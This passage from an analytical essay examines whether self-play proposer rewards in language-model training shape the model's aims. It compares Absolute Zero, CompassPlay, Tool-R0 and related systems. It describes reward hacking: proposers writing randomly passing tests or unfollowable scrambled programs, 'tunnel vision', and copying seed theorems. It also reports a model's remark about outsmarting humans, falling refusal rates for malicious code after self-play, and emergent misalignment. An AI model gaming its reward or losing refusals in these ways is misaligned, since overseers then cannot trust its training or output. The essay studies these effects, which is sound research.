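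In the coding experiments, the reference set consists of 32 problems from MATH, which never appear in the proposer's prompt. *CompassPlay* gives the average accuracy on three coding tests and five mathematics tests over the last quarter of training, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Training | Runs | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | n/a | 46.63 | 40.54 |
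| Solve-only training | 1 | 55.01 | 48.03 |
| Difficulty reward | 3 | 56.91 ± 0.72 | 47.72 ± 1.07 |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 58.41 ± 0.18 | 50.37 ± 2.87 |

Gradient alignment beat the difficulty reward on all eight tests. Its lead of 1.5 points on coding is about twice the larger of the two rewards' spreads across runs. Its lead of 2.65 points on mathematics is smaller than the spread among the alignment runs, so it remains uncertain after three runs. Alignment also uses more compute, averaging 95 GPU-hours per run against 71. When each used about 69 GPU-hours, alignment led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. The alignment reward also depends on 32 worked mathematics problems that the difficulty reward never uses, so part of any advantage in mathematics may come from those problems and not from a better measure of progress.

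In the solve-only run, which had no proposer reward, the model did slightly better on mathematics than the average model trained with one, but worse on coding. Zhao and colleagues had found that the proposer's reward helped modestly, raising the overall average from 45.4 to 46.8. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one 32-billion-parameter model to insert bugs into real software and repair them, with a proposer reward adapted from Absolute Zero. Rewarding any valid bug, regardless of its solve rate, hardly changed the results. If tasks with high learnability rewards taught much more than other tasks, removing the reward should have lowered these systems' performance more than it did.

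Cowsik and colleagues devised a forecast that needs no reference problems. They measure how the learning network's weights have moved over the latter half of training so far, and reward programs whose gradient aligns with that movement. They reason that the effects of lessons worth learning add up over time, while those of random bytes cancel out. A program the network has mastered produces almost no gradient, so it earns little reward. This is closer than *CompassPlay* to rewarding a network's progress on its own terms, but the formula takes the absolute value of the alignment, so a program that would undo recent learning can score as highly as one that would continue it. The learning network did get better at predicting real text, images and music, none of which it trained on, and it improved faster with added computation than a network trained on programs from a fixed distribution. As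 in SOAR, the network that sets the tasks and the one that learns from them have separate weights.

| Reward | What the training program computes | When | Does anyone observe improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate (Zhao and colleagues) | Share of failed attempts, or zero if all or none succeed | Before the solver trains on the task | No |
| Measured gain (Sundaram and colleagues) | Change in accuracy on chosen hard problems | After a student has trained on 64 tasks for ten steps | Yes, in a separate copy |
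| Alignment with reference problems (*CompassPlay*) | Cosine between the task's gradient and the reference gradient | Before the solver trains on the task | No, it is a forecast |
| Alignment with past learning (Cowsik and colleagues) | Match between the program's gradient and recent weight changes | At the learning network's current weights | Past learning only |

### Earning the reward without teaching

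If a proposer could earn its reward only by setting instructive tasks, that would support the first premise even if the reward formula measured only failure. Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable proposer can earn the reward in other ways. Their reward is 1 minus 1.8 times the solve rate, or −0.8 for bugs that the solver always or never fixes. This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so the expected reward is still highest at a success probability of 0.26 (they put it at "around 0.2").

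In this setting the proposer also writes the tests that judge a repair, so it could write a test that passes at random 26 percent of the time. Every bug would then have the ideal solve rate whatever the solver did, and the solver would learn nothing. Requiring tests to be deterministic doesn't prevent this, because a test can compute a number from the text of the submitted repair and pass or fail it based on that number. If the proposer no longer wrote the tests, it could still hide a randomly failing function in the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that no solver could find the function.

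Absolute Zero's proposer has less room to earn reward from tasks that teach the solver nothing, because Python works out the answers. But it could still come close to doing so. For example, it could write a program that scrambles its input through thousands of arithmetic steps, more than the model can follow, and returns the remainder after division by four. The program always gives the same answer for the same input, so it passes the check for determinism. A solver that can only guess will be right a quarter of the time, which makes the proposer's expected reward 0.65, practically the maximum.

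Wei and colleagues call the other strategy tunnel vision, and it needs no trickery. The proposer finds one feature that controls difficulty and increases it as the solver improves. Their example is long multiplication, where the proposer can always use longer numbers. The proposer can also chain puzzles together. If the solver gets a certain kind of puzzle right 70 percent of the time, it will get a chain of four right about 24 percent of the time. Once practice has raised its success rate on single puzzles to 90 percent, it will get a chain of thirteen right about 25 percent of the time. The proposer's reward stays near its peak throughout, while the solver practises only one kind of puzzle.

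Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical and do not report seeing them in training. Their system improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. But milder problems similar to tunnel vision have appeared in practice. SOAR's learnability teachers, for example, asked narrow questions. When Wei and colleagues asked for bugs without giving detailed guidance, the model settled into trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned less from them.

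Rewards closer to learning progress can also be exploited. For its experiments in the proof language Lean, *CompassPlay* gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and asked for a new one. It rewarded the proposer according to how closely the gradient for the new theorem's proof aligned with the gradient for the seed's proof. A gradient aligns perfectly with itself, so the easiest way to score highly was to return the seed. By iteration 75, 96 percent of the proposer's eligible theorems were near-copies of their seeds. In an earlier check, more than three quarters were exact copies apart from changed names. Under the plain difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1 percent by iteration 40.

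*CompassPlay* then multiplied the alignment score by a measure of how much the new theorem's wording differed from the seed's. Copying stayed below 0.5 percent from iteration 60 onward. With this repaired reward, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems by iteration 150, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, and it matched the difficulty reward's final total with 40 percent less computing time. These are single runs. Even the solver trained with the copying proposer was about three targets ahead of the difficulty-reward solver over most of the run, compared with about fourteen for the repaired version. But the copying proposer collected nearly the whole reward while contributing almost no new theorems, which it would not have done if it had aimed to help the solver.

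### Could a model infer what the reward is for?

A defender of the premise can accept all this and reply that a capable model may work out what its designers want. Human text often describes teachers, exercises and training schedules, and it now includes papers about self-play. Wei and colleagues even tell the model in its prompt that its bugs will become training data for a bug-fixing AI system. The model could easily guess that it is the system being trained. A model that guessed this might set hard tasks in order to improve, and the solve-rate formula would reward it for doing so.

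The mechanism is plausible, though limited. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the model writes out its reasoning before it proposes a puzzle. If thoughts about helping a learner tend to come before highly rewarded puzzles, training will reinforce those thoughts along with the puzzles.

The prompt is a better basis for the inference than the pattern of rewards. The rewards never appear in the model's input, and they are a noisy measure of difficulty. With eight attempts per puzzle, a puzzle of ideal difficulty gets no reward about one time in eleven, while a puzzle that the solver gets right only 5 percent of the time gets the top reward of 0.875 more than a quarter of the time. Wei and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise is why solve-rate feedback did so little in their system.

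Training would also work against the inferred purpose wherever that purpose conflicts with the reward. Suppose the most instructive puzzle available is one that the solver gets right half the time. A model that chooses it for that reason can expect a reward of 0.50, while a model that simply aims for difficulty can expect 0.65. Over many updates, the reasoning behind the first choice becomes less likely. When the most instructive puzzles are also the hard ones, this pressure is absent and an aim to improve could persist.

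Better understanding doesn't clearly support the premise either. Wei and colleagues remark that a proposer unaware of its own setting might never find the exploits, even if it were superintelligent. But a model aware enough to guess its designers' purpose could also see how to earn reward without serving it.

A proposer's written reasoning gives partial evidence of its aims. Zhao and colleagues print one passage from a Llama model trained with their method, in which the stated aim is to "outsmart" intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. That sounds more like trying to stump others than planning its own practice, but it is only one passage, chosen because it was alarming. A systematic count of how often proposers mention teaching, learning or their own improvement, before and after training, would be better evidence.

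If a model did set tasks in order to improve, it would have got that aim from the prompt and from human text. A solve-rate reward would not strengthen the aim and might weaken it. SOAR's reward could strengthen it, because a teacher that guessed the reward's purpose and acted on the guess would write more useful questions and get more reward, though the reward would still be for improving another network.

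## What changes when both roles share one set of weights

According to the second premise, sharing weights puts what the model learns from proposing tasks in the same network that acts. With a solve-rate reward, it learns more about hard tasks than about improvement. Sharing might also have a stronger effect, in which training changes how the network solves tasks so as to raise its reward for setting them. The objective in Absolute Zero would have this effect if training maximised it exactly. The actual update does not, so the two roles influence each other only through their shared parameters and the tasks that pass between them.

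### One objective or two

For a task $x$, let $p_\theta(x)$ be the chance that a solver with weights $\theta$ succeeds. With $n$ attempts per task, the expected reward for proposing it is $R(p) = (1-p) - (1-p)^n$, as in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues state their method as a single maximisation over one set of weights. In this notation, and leaving format penalties aside, the quantity to maximise is

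$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(p_\theta(x)) + \lambda\, p_\theta(x)\,\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the solver's reward counts. The weights $\theta$ appear in three places: they determine which tasks the model proposes, how much reward it gets for proposing them, and how often it solves them.

Separate copies have two problems to solve instead of one. The proposer has its own weights $\phi$:

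$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R(p_\theta(x))\big] \qquad\qquad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[p_\theta(x)\big]$$

When the two roles have separate weights, the proposer can increase its reward only by changing the tasks, and the solver only by getting better at them. *CompassPlay* writes the proposer's objective for this case, as a maximisation over the proposer's weights $\phi$ alone, although a single model plays both roles in its coding runs. Maximising the same objective over shared weights would train a different model.

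### What exact optimisation would do

Zhao and colleagues don't work out what maximising their single objective exactly would involve. The following calculation is not theirs, but it needs only their formulas. Give the two rewards equal weight, so that $\lambda = 1$. The sum is then

$$R(p) + p = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

which is the chance that at least one of the $n$ attempts succeeds. The proposer's reward for failure has cancelled most of the solver's reward for success. With eight attempts, a solver that gets a puzzle right half the time already scores 0.996 out of a possible 1, so it has almost nothing to gain from becoming reliable.

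The solver's incentive to improve is the slope of this sum with respect to $p$, which is $n(1-p)^{n-1}$. With the solver's reward alone, the slope would be 1 at every value of $p$.

| Chance that the solver succeeds | Proposer's reward | Sum of both rewards | Solver's incentive (normally 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 5.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 3.83 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
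| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.99998 | 0.0005 |

The incentive falls to about 6 percent of its usual size when the solver succeeds half the time, and grows to several times its usual size on puzzles the solver almost never gets right. Under exact optimisation, the solver would therefore learn to solve most puzzles once in eight tries but few of them every time.

If $\lambda$ were smaller, so that the solver's reward counted half as much as the proposer's, the slope would be negative wherever the solver succeeded more than about a third of the time. Training would then make right answers less likely, because the model would lose more as a proposer than it gained as a solver. The working system instead gives the solver's success more weight, since its half-point penalty for wrong answers makes a success worth 1.5 points more than a failure. With that penalty, the incentive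 at a success rate of one half would be 37.5 percent of its usual size.

The proposer would change too. Rewarding success alone favours easy tasks, while the proposer's reward favours hard ones. With equal weights, the sum of the two rewards rises all the way to $p = 1$, so the highest-scoring puzzle is one that the solver never fails. However, raising the success rate beyond one half adds less than 0.005 points to the sum.

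The conflict also arises without the solve-rate formula. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to design interactive environments, such as games and simulated tool-use jobs, and to act in them. As designer, the model also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward is the agent's score with the hint minus the agent's score without it. If a training program added the agent's unaided score to this reward, the two unaided scores would cancel, leaving only the score with the hint. An exact optimiser would then have no reason to make the agent succeed unaided, even though that is the ability the developers want.

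### What the update leaves out

The exact gradient of the single objective has two parts, one for changing the tasks and one for changing the solver's success on them:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R + \lambda p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(R'(p) + \lambda)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Each part contains both rewards, which makes four terms in all. The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses only two of them.

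| Reward | Response that the term adjusts | Effect of the term | In the actual update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's | The proposal | Makes tasks with high rewards more likely | Yes |
| Proposer's | The solver's attempts | Discourages success on tasks that the solver gets right more than 26 percent of the time | No |
| Solver's | The proposal | Makes easy tasks more likely | No |
| Solver's | The solver's attempts | Makes right answers more likely | Yes |

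The terms are missing because the program treats the proposer's reward as a fixed number and, as in the worked example earlier, credits it only to the proposal. For a proposal $x$ and an answer $y$, with advantages $A_P$ and $A_S$, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(A_P\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid \text{propose}) + A_S\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \text{solve})\big)$$

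If two identical copies of the model were trained separately, one as the proposer and the other as the solver, then on the first step the proposer's copy would receive the first term and the solver's copy the second. A shared model receives the sum. Sharing makes no other difference to the update, so a solver that shares its weights with the proposer, like a separate solver, gets no reward for failing a puzzle.

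A small design change would restore the missing terms. If the model wrote a puzzle and its solution in one response, and the program scored the whole response with the sum of both rewards, every token would get credit for everything that followed from it. The model could then learn to write puzzles that it solves only occasionally. Absolute Zero avoids this by scoring proposals and solutions separately.

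Zhao and colleagues describe the two roles' rewards as mildly adversarial. This follows from the reward formulas, because a lower solve rate, as long as it stays above zero, raises the proposer's reward and lowers the solver's. Two networks on different computers would show the same pattern, so it doesn't require a struggle inside a single network.

One result fits the missing terms. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* compares Absolute Zero models with the models they started from, giving each the same number of tries at coding and mathematics problems and counting a problem as solved if any try succeeds. The trained models do better with few tries, while the original models do better with many, though the difference with many tries is not statistically significant. Exact optimisation with equal weights would have trained the model to succeed at least once in eight tries,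 so it should have produced gains with several tries and not mainly with one or a few. The comparison is indirect because the test problems came from public benchmarks, not from the model's own puzzles.

### How one role's training can still change the other

Every parameter that the proposer's term moves is also a parameter of the solver. Call the direction in which the proposer's reward moves the weights $g_P$, and the direction that would raise the solver's average success $g_S$. After a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_P$, the solver's success changes by about

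$$\eta\,\langle g_P, g_S\rangle$$

When the inner product of the two roles' gradients is positive, learning to set tasks also makes the model better at solving them, which is called transfer. A negative inner product is called gradient interference, because each role's training undoes some of the other's. If the roles use separate copies of the model, training the proposer doesn't change the solver's weights, so neither effect can occur.

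The inner product depends on how much the two roles have in common when the network processes their prompts. A toy model shows how the role prompt can keep two behaviours apart. Suppose that a model's tendency to write elaborate code in role $r$ is

$$u_r = c\,a + b_r$$

where the weight $a$ is active in both roles, with strength $c$, and the weight $b_r$ is active only under the prompt for role $r$. If training raises this tendency in the proposer alone, it moves $a$ and $b_P$ together, and the solver's tendency rises by a fraction

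$$\frac{\Delta u_S}{\Delta u_P} = \frac{c^2}{1 + c^2}$$

of the proposer's increase. When $c = 1$, half of the lesson reaches the solver. When $c = 3$ it is nine tenths, and when $c = 1/3$ it is one tenth.

If the solver's training pushes down the tendency to write elaborate code as hard as the proposer's training pushes it up, the two pushes on the shared weight $a$ cancel. The proposer's own weight still rises and the solver's falls, so the model learns to write elaborate code as proposer and plain code as solver. A real network has no weights reserved for one prompt, but different prompts produce different activity inside it, which has a similar effect. The two role prompts differ in every training example, so the network has a reliable cue for telling the roles apart. Using that cue is the easiest way to satisfy both roles' training when they conflict.

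The Absolute Zero Reasoner shows a pattern of this kind. In induction tasks, the solver has to write a program that does the same job as one the proposer wrote earlier, and the same network plays both roles. Zhao and colleagues scored both programs for how hard they are to follow, and the proposer's scored 0.27 points higher on average. They say the proposer makes code look convoluted and the solver writes more efficient versions. The difference is small, and training may not be its only cause. The proposer is prompted to make tasks difficult and the solver to write a program that fits the examples, so the untrained model might also write differently in the two roles.

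Changes during training are better evidence that the model learns different habits under different prompts, even though the weights are shared. Responses grew much longer when the solver had to find an input that gives a known output, where the model learned to test one guess after another. They grew only modestly longer when it had to predict an output or write a program.

The two lessons don't conflict on every point. The solver doesn't choose its tasks, so its reward never penalises a preference for hard ones. In the toy model, such a preference learned as proposer would carry over to the solver in proportion to $c^2/(1+c^2)$, and nothing in the solver's training would counteract it. This is the best mathematical case for the second premise, and it applies to any prompt that activates the shared weights. But $c$ has to be measured, and we would need separate evidence to know whether the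 preference appears outside self-play.

The two roles could plausibly share a feature that tracks difficulty, since the proposer has to judge how hard a program will be and the solver benefits from knowing how long to think. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* collected 800 output-prediction puzzles from different stages of training and gave them to a trained 7-billion-parameter model and to its untrained original. Puzzles from later stages were harder, and the trained model wrote longer answers to them and shorter answers to easy ones, adjusting its length more than the original did. Something in the trained model therefore tracks difficulty while it solves. This may have come from setting tasks or from practice at solving them, and finding out which would require a comparison with solve-only training.

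The study also found that self-play left about 45.7 percent of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter coding model exactly the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning on fixed problems left more parameters unchanged, and training on worked examples left fewer. The study suggests that self-play falls in between because the model both generates its data and learns from it. But the models it compared came from different public projects, so their training data and methods differed in other ways too.

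Even an exact count would not settle how much the roles overlap, because it does not separate the changes caused by the proposer's reward from those caused by the solver's. The two sets of changes can also fall on the same parameters and help each other, or fall on different parameters and still interfere, because later layers combine the results. The inner product between the two roles' gradients, recorded throughout training, would be a more direct measure.

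The study's entropy figures have a similar limit. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it usually falls during reinforcement learning as the model becomes more settled in its answers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, overall entropy fell less when the proposer role received no updates. The study attributes this to two sets of updates putting twice the pressure on one network. But removing the proposer's updates would also keep the proposals more varied, which alone would raise the overall figure. In the standard runs, the shared model's entropy stayed higher throughout when it wrote tasks than when it solved them.

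### Removing the proposer's reward

If the full method scores better than solve-only training, the proposer's reward helped, either by improving the tasks or by changing the solver's weights directly.

Zhao and colleagues made this comparison with the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly all of the full method's 1.4-point lead came from mathematics, where it scored 38.4 against 36.0. The coding scores were 55.2 and 54.8. The mathematics average covers six tests, and two of them are contest papers with only 30 questions each. One question on either paper changes the average by more than half a point, so the mathematics gap equals about four of these questions.

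They were surprised that the effect was so small, and suggested that proposer training might be improving the tasks while also interfering with the solver, as can happen when one network learns several tasks at once. That interference would hide a larger benefit from the better tasks. It is equally possible that the original model already wrote decent puzzles and that rewarding better ones added little.

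*CompassPlay*'s rerun with the coding version of the model showed a benefit in coding and almost no difference in mathematics, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. The two papers used different tests, and two of *CompassPlay*'s three coding tests require the model to give the input or output of a program, as the training tasks do. But the largest coding gain, about three points, was on the third test, LiveCodeBench, so practice on similar questions doesn't explain all of the benefit.

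Although the mathematics results were nearly tied overall, there were large differences in both directions on individual tests. Solve-only training scored 5.4 points higher than the full method on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 6.2 points lower on AMC23, a contest with 40 questions. Some of this may be luck, since there was only one solve-only run. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the proposer's reward helps slightly on at least some tests. They show no sign of severe interference in these 7-billion-parameter models, since that would have left the full method clearly behind.

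Neither comparison can separate the effect of better tasks from the effect of changed weights, because the proposer's reward causes both changes. To separate them, an experiment would have to train the proposer in both conditions and vary only whether it shares weights with the solver.

### Separating the weights

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, in which small models learn to use software tools. A generator, which corresponds to the proposer, writes a user's request, a menu of available tools and the correct tool call, meaning the tool's name and the values to send it. The solver sees the request and the menu and must produce the call. In the standard version, the two roles start as copies of one model and then train separately, in turns. The generator trains for 50 steps against a frozen solver and then writes 10,000 candidate tasks. Filters reduce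 these to 2,000, and the solver trains on them for 50 steps. The cycle runs three times.

Acikgoz and colleagues trained a task generator and a solver, both starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When the two had separate weights and both learned, the solver's average score on five tests of tool use rose from 24.85 to 47.84. When they shared weights, the score reached only 30.42. With separate weights but a frozen generator, it reached 41.65.

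| Experiment | Shared, both roles rewarded | Shared, solve-only | Separate copies, both trained | Separate copies, proposer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, coding and mathematics | 46.8 | 45.4 | – | – |
| *CompassPlay*'s rerun, coding | 56.91 | 55.01 | – | – |
| *CompassPlay*'s rerun, mathematics | 47.72 | 48.03 | – | – |
| Tool-R0, tool use | 30.42 | – | 47.84 | 41.65 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different tests. Freezing the proposer is also a slightly different control from solve-only training, in which the proposer's weights still change as the solver learns.

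A model that shared its weights with a trained generator scored 11 points lower than one that learned from an untrained generator. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute this to gradient interference. They argue that the generator is rewarded for exploring many kinds of task, while the solver must produce exact actions to be rewarded, and that the opposing gradients make the network forget what it has learned in each role. They conclude that separate parameters are essential for open-ended tool use. They have not yet done a full statistical analysis over repeated runs, but they report that early repetitions agreed.

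Interference is a reasonable explanation, but the setup allows others. In Tool-R0, the generator writes the answer key and the solver checks it. The system keeps a task only if the solver's answers consistently agree with the key. The solver also rates how much sense each task makes, and that rating is part of the generator's reward. If one network plays both roles, the solver probably makes the same mistakes as the generator, so wrong answer keys can pass. Separate copies start with the same mistakes but may diverge as they train. Sharing weights could therefore have damaged the training data as well as the network. The data problem cannot arise in the same way in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, because Python works out the answers.

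The training schedule may matter too. Absolute Zero puts both roles into every batch, so each role's examples immediately oppose changes that would harm that role. If the shared-weight version of Tool-R0 kept the usual schedule of training the roles in turns, 50 steps of generator training could erode the solver's skills before the solver trained again.

Taking turns does not always cause such damage. Jiang and colleagues, whose planning-problem system OPT-Zero also alternates between the roles with one set of weights, claim that knowledge transfers between the roles and call this a key advantage of sharing weights. The proposer has to write a planning problem in words, together with its mathematical form and the code that solves it. An outside optimisation program checks the mathematics, and the proposer loses reward if its code gives the wrong result. Learning to propose therefore gives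 the model practice in formulating and coding, which the solver also has to do. The solver reconstructs the mathematics from a description in words, and Jiang and colleagues expect this to help the model write well-formed problems.

It is credible that knowledge passes between the roles, because OPT-Zero rewards the same skill in both. The paper supports this with comparisons that replace the detailed proposer reward with a simpler one or with one based on the solve rate, and both replacements do worse. These results show that the choice of reward matters, but they don't establish that knowledge passes between the roles, because a better reward could produce better problems and help a separate solver just as much.

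The two systems suggest that transfer is likely when the proposer's reward depends on correct answers and those answers are independently checked, because the proposer then practises the solver's job. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the proposer gets no reward for knowing the answer, so it practises writing valid programs and judging their difficulty. Tool-R0's generator writes answers, but no outside program checks them, so it may practise the solver's errors as well as the solver's skill.

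SPADE counts against the claim that tool use requires separate weights. Both roles use the same model with different system prompts, and both rewards update it. Liu and colleagues report gains of 10.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 5.7 points for a 30-billion-parameter model on a test of multi-turn tool calls. These results show that a shared model can learn to use tools, though separate copies might still do better in a comparison that changed only whether the weights were shared. Liu and colleagues also base the designer's environments on documents from a large text collection, because they think that self-play without outside material limits a model to what it already knows and amplifies its errors.

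Model size may be one reason the results differ. A larger network has more room to store two behaviours without one disturbing the other, so interference should shrink as models grow. With shared weights, the gains in Absolute Zero rose from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coding model to about 10 for one with 7 billion and 13 for one with 14 billion. Shrinking interference could explain this, but larger models may also set better puzzles and learn more from each one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points, so size is not the only factor. Running the Tool-R0 comparison at several sizes would show whether the gap between shared and separate weights closes as models grow.

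### Why the scores don't measure motives

These experiments measure ability. A 17-point gap between shared and separate weights shows that sharing can make a model much worse at a job, and a solve-only comparison shows how much the proposer's reward adds to a test score. Both results are relevant to the second premise because they show that the proposer's training can affect what the solver is able to do. But the premise holds only if that training affects what the model tends to pursue, and measures of ability are weak evidence of that.

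In all of these tests, the researchers choose the problems, so a model that would always pick the harder of two assignments never gets to choose. Its preference can affect the score only indirectly, and could raise or lower it. The model might persist longer on a hard contest problem and score higher, or complicate an easy one and score lower.

Training one role can also affect the shared model's skills and motives differently. Suppose the generator's training in Tool-R0 ruined the solver's ability to make exact tool calls but left a strong preference for demanding requests in the shared weights. The model would score badly and still have that preference. Now suppose OPT-Zero's proposer passes on all its skill at writing optimisation code. The shared model would score well, but it might have no drive to work on optimisation problems beyond the ones users bring it.

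Absolute Zero's 1.4-point advantage over solve-only training is also not evidence about motives, because it could come from a model that had learned to seek hard tasks everywhere or from one that had learned only to write better puzzles on request. But the two scores are close, so the models are about equally able. If they chose different tasks, the proposer's reward would be a more likely cause than ability.

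## Whether a lesson learned while setting tasks carries over to other behaviour

The third premise is that the network stores the proposer's lesson as a general aim. If it does, a model that learned to favour hard puzzles during self-play should also favour hard work when it chats with a user or plans a project. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The available evidence is one strange passage written by a proposer, some safety tests on finished Absolute Zero models, and a larger number of studies on models that learn one bad habit and then misbehave in unrelated ways.

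### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, an Absolute Zero model based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote a passage about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and treat it as a reason for humans to oversee such training.

The model was designing a puzzle when it made the remark about humans. It began its reasoning by calling for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output is extremely hard to deduce, and the remark came next. The passage resembles an exaggerated paraphrase of the proposer's prompt, which calls the puzzle an I.Q. test and instructs the model to start by planning how the program will be challenging. An I.Q. test ranks people by intelligence, so the prompt is also a plausible source for the phrase about less intelligent humans. The solver's prompts contain nothing similar. They present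 the puzzle, tell the model to think step by step and specify the format of the answer.

Zhao and colleagues mention "several instances" of worrying reasoning but give no count. The model wrote 64 proposals per step for each of the three task types, or about 25,000 by step 132, so a handful of odd passages would mean little.

Zhao and colleagues also report no comparison with the untrained model, although it wrote the first few hundred puzzles in the buffer under the same proposer prompts. If its reasoning for those puzzles contains similar boasts, self-play did not cause them. The starting model does seem to matter, because they trained five Qwen models with the same method but report such passages only from the Llama model.

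They also don't show any such talk outside the proposer role, for instance in the solver's attempts or in ordinary conversation. The passage is what we would expect from a skill limited to that role, so it gives the third premise almost no support.

### A conjecture about a solver's qualms

In an online discussion of the Absolute Zero paper, one commenter suggested how self-play might make a model behave worse in general. The proposer might come up with puzzles that are hard because the solver is reluctant to solve them, either because they involve hacking or because their wording suggests that a solution would help someone do harm. The solver would learn to overcome this reluctance, and that lesson might carry over to its other behaviour. This was a worry, and the commenter had no evidence that it had happened.

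The reward rules allow this, because the proposer gets the same reward whether the solver refuses a puzzle or gets the arithmetic wrong. But the solver loses reward every time it refuses.

The proposer can also add an unpleasant framing through the comments in its programs, which the solver reads, and through the free-form message to the solver that comes with each induction puzzle. When Zhao and colleagues removed the comments, performance dropped significantly. They suspect that comments carry hints from one role to the other, so comments probably affect what the solver does.

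Most of the puzzles are about lists, strings and numbers, and predicting what a program returns is very different from helping someone break into a computer. Zhao and colleagues released their training logs, so researchers could check what share of the solver's failures were refusals and whether that share fell during training.

Another participant in the discussion disagreed, blaming reinforcement learning itself rather than a model's control over its own training. He argued that all current reinforcement learning makes models less well-behaved by default because they learn from a reward signal instead of from human examples. If he is right, models that never set a task should also become less well-behaved.

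### Fewer refusals after self-play

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how self-play changed the safety of four Absolute Zero models. They gave each model harmful requests before and after training, under ordinary prompts that describe it as a helpful assistant or a helpful code generator. Three of the four tests cover many kinds of harm and are scored by the share of replies that an automatic judge rated safe. They ran the fourth, RedCode-Gen, only on the coding models. It consists of 160 requests for malicious code and is scored by the share that the model refused.

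| Starting model | HarmBench, safe (%) | HEx-PHI, safe (%) | SALAD-Bench, safe (%) | RedCode-Gen, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, coding | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

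Every safety score fell after self-play. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before self-play and one afterwards. Shao and colleagues also retrained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. They note that this happened even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

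Training under the two role prompts changed how the models replied under other prompts, which is the kind of carry-over this section is about. But Shao and colleagues compare the models only before and after self-play, with no control model trained only to solve tasks, so their results do not show whether the proposer's reward contributed to the change.

Two other systems in the same study suggest that a model can become less safe without being rewarded for setting tasks. SEAgent learns to operate a computer from tasks written by a separate curriculum generator. Its rate of unsafe completions on a set of risky computer tasks rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. AgentGen, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, learned from worked examples of planning tasks, and its safety score fell. Both systems differ from Absolute Zero in many ways, but their results are consistent with the view that training the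 solver is enough to make a model less safe.

There is also a simple explanation that involves no drive. Absolute Zero rewards only valid puzzles and correct answers, never refusals, so a general habit of always producing something would be rewarded in both roles. The fall was steepest for requests to write code, which most resemble the training. A model with this habit would write malware or an easy quiz if asked. The safety tests don't show which tasks it would choose for itself.

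Later safety training can partly reverse the change. A short round raised the smaller general-purpose model's HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, compared with 64.0 percent before self-play.

### From a narrow lesson to a broad change

Experiments had already shown that a game-playing agent can carry the wrong aim from its training into a new setting. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the end anyway. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. The result is an experimental counterpart of the thought experiment with red doors. But the agent carried its aim only from one level of a game to another, a much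 smaller step than from puzzle-writing to general conduct.

Language models can also carry a lesson over to less closely related behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on example responses) using 6,000 samples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

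Narrow training can cause wider misalignment even when the lesson is harmless. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to state unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained to state popular tastes did not. Writing hard puzzles is also harmless, but this result suggests that training a model to do so in self-play could still affect its other behaviour.

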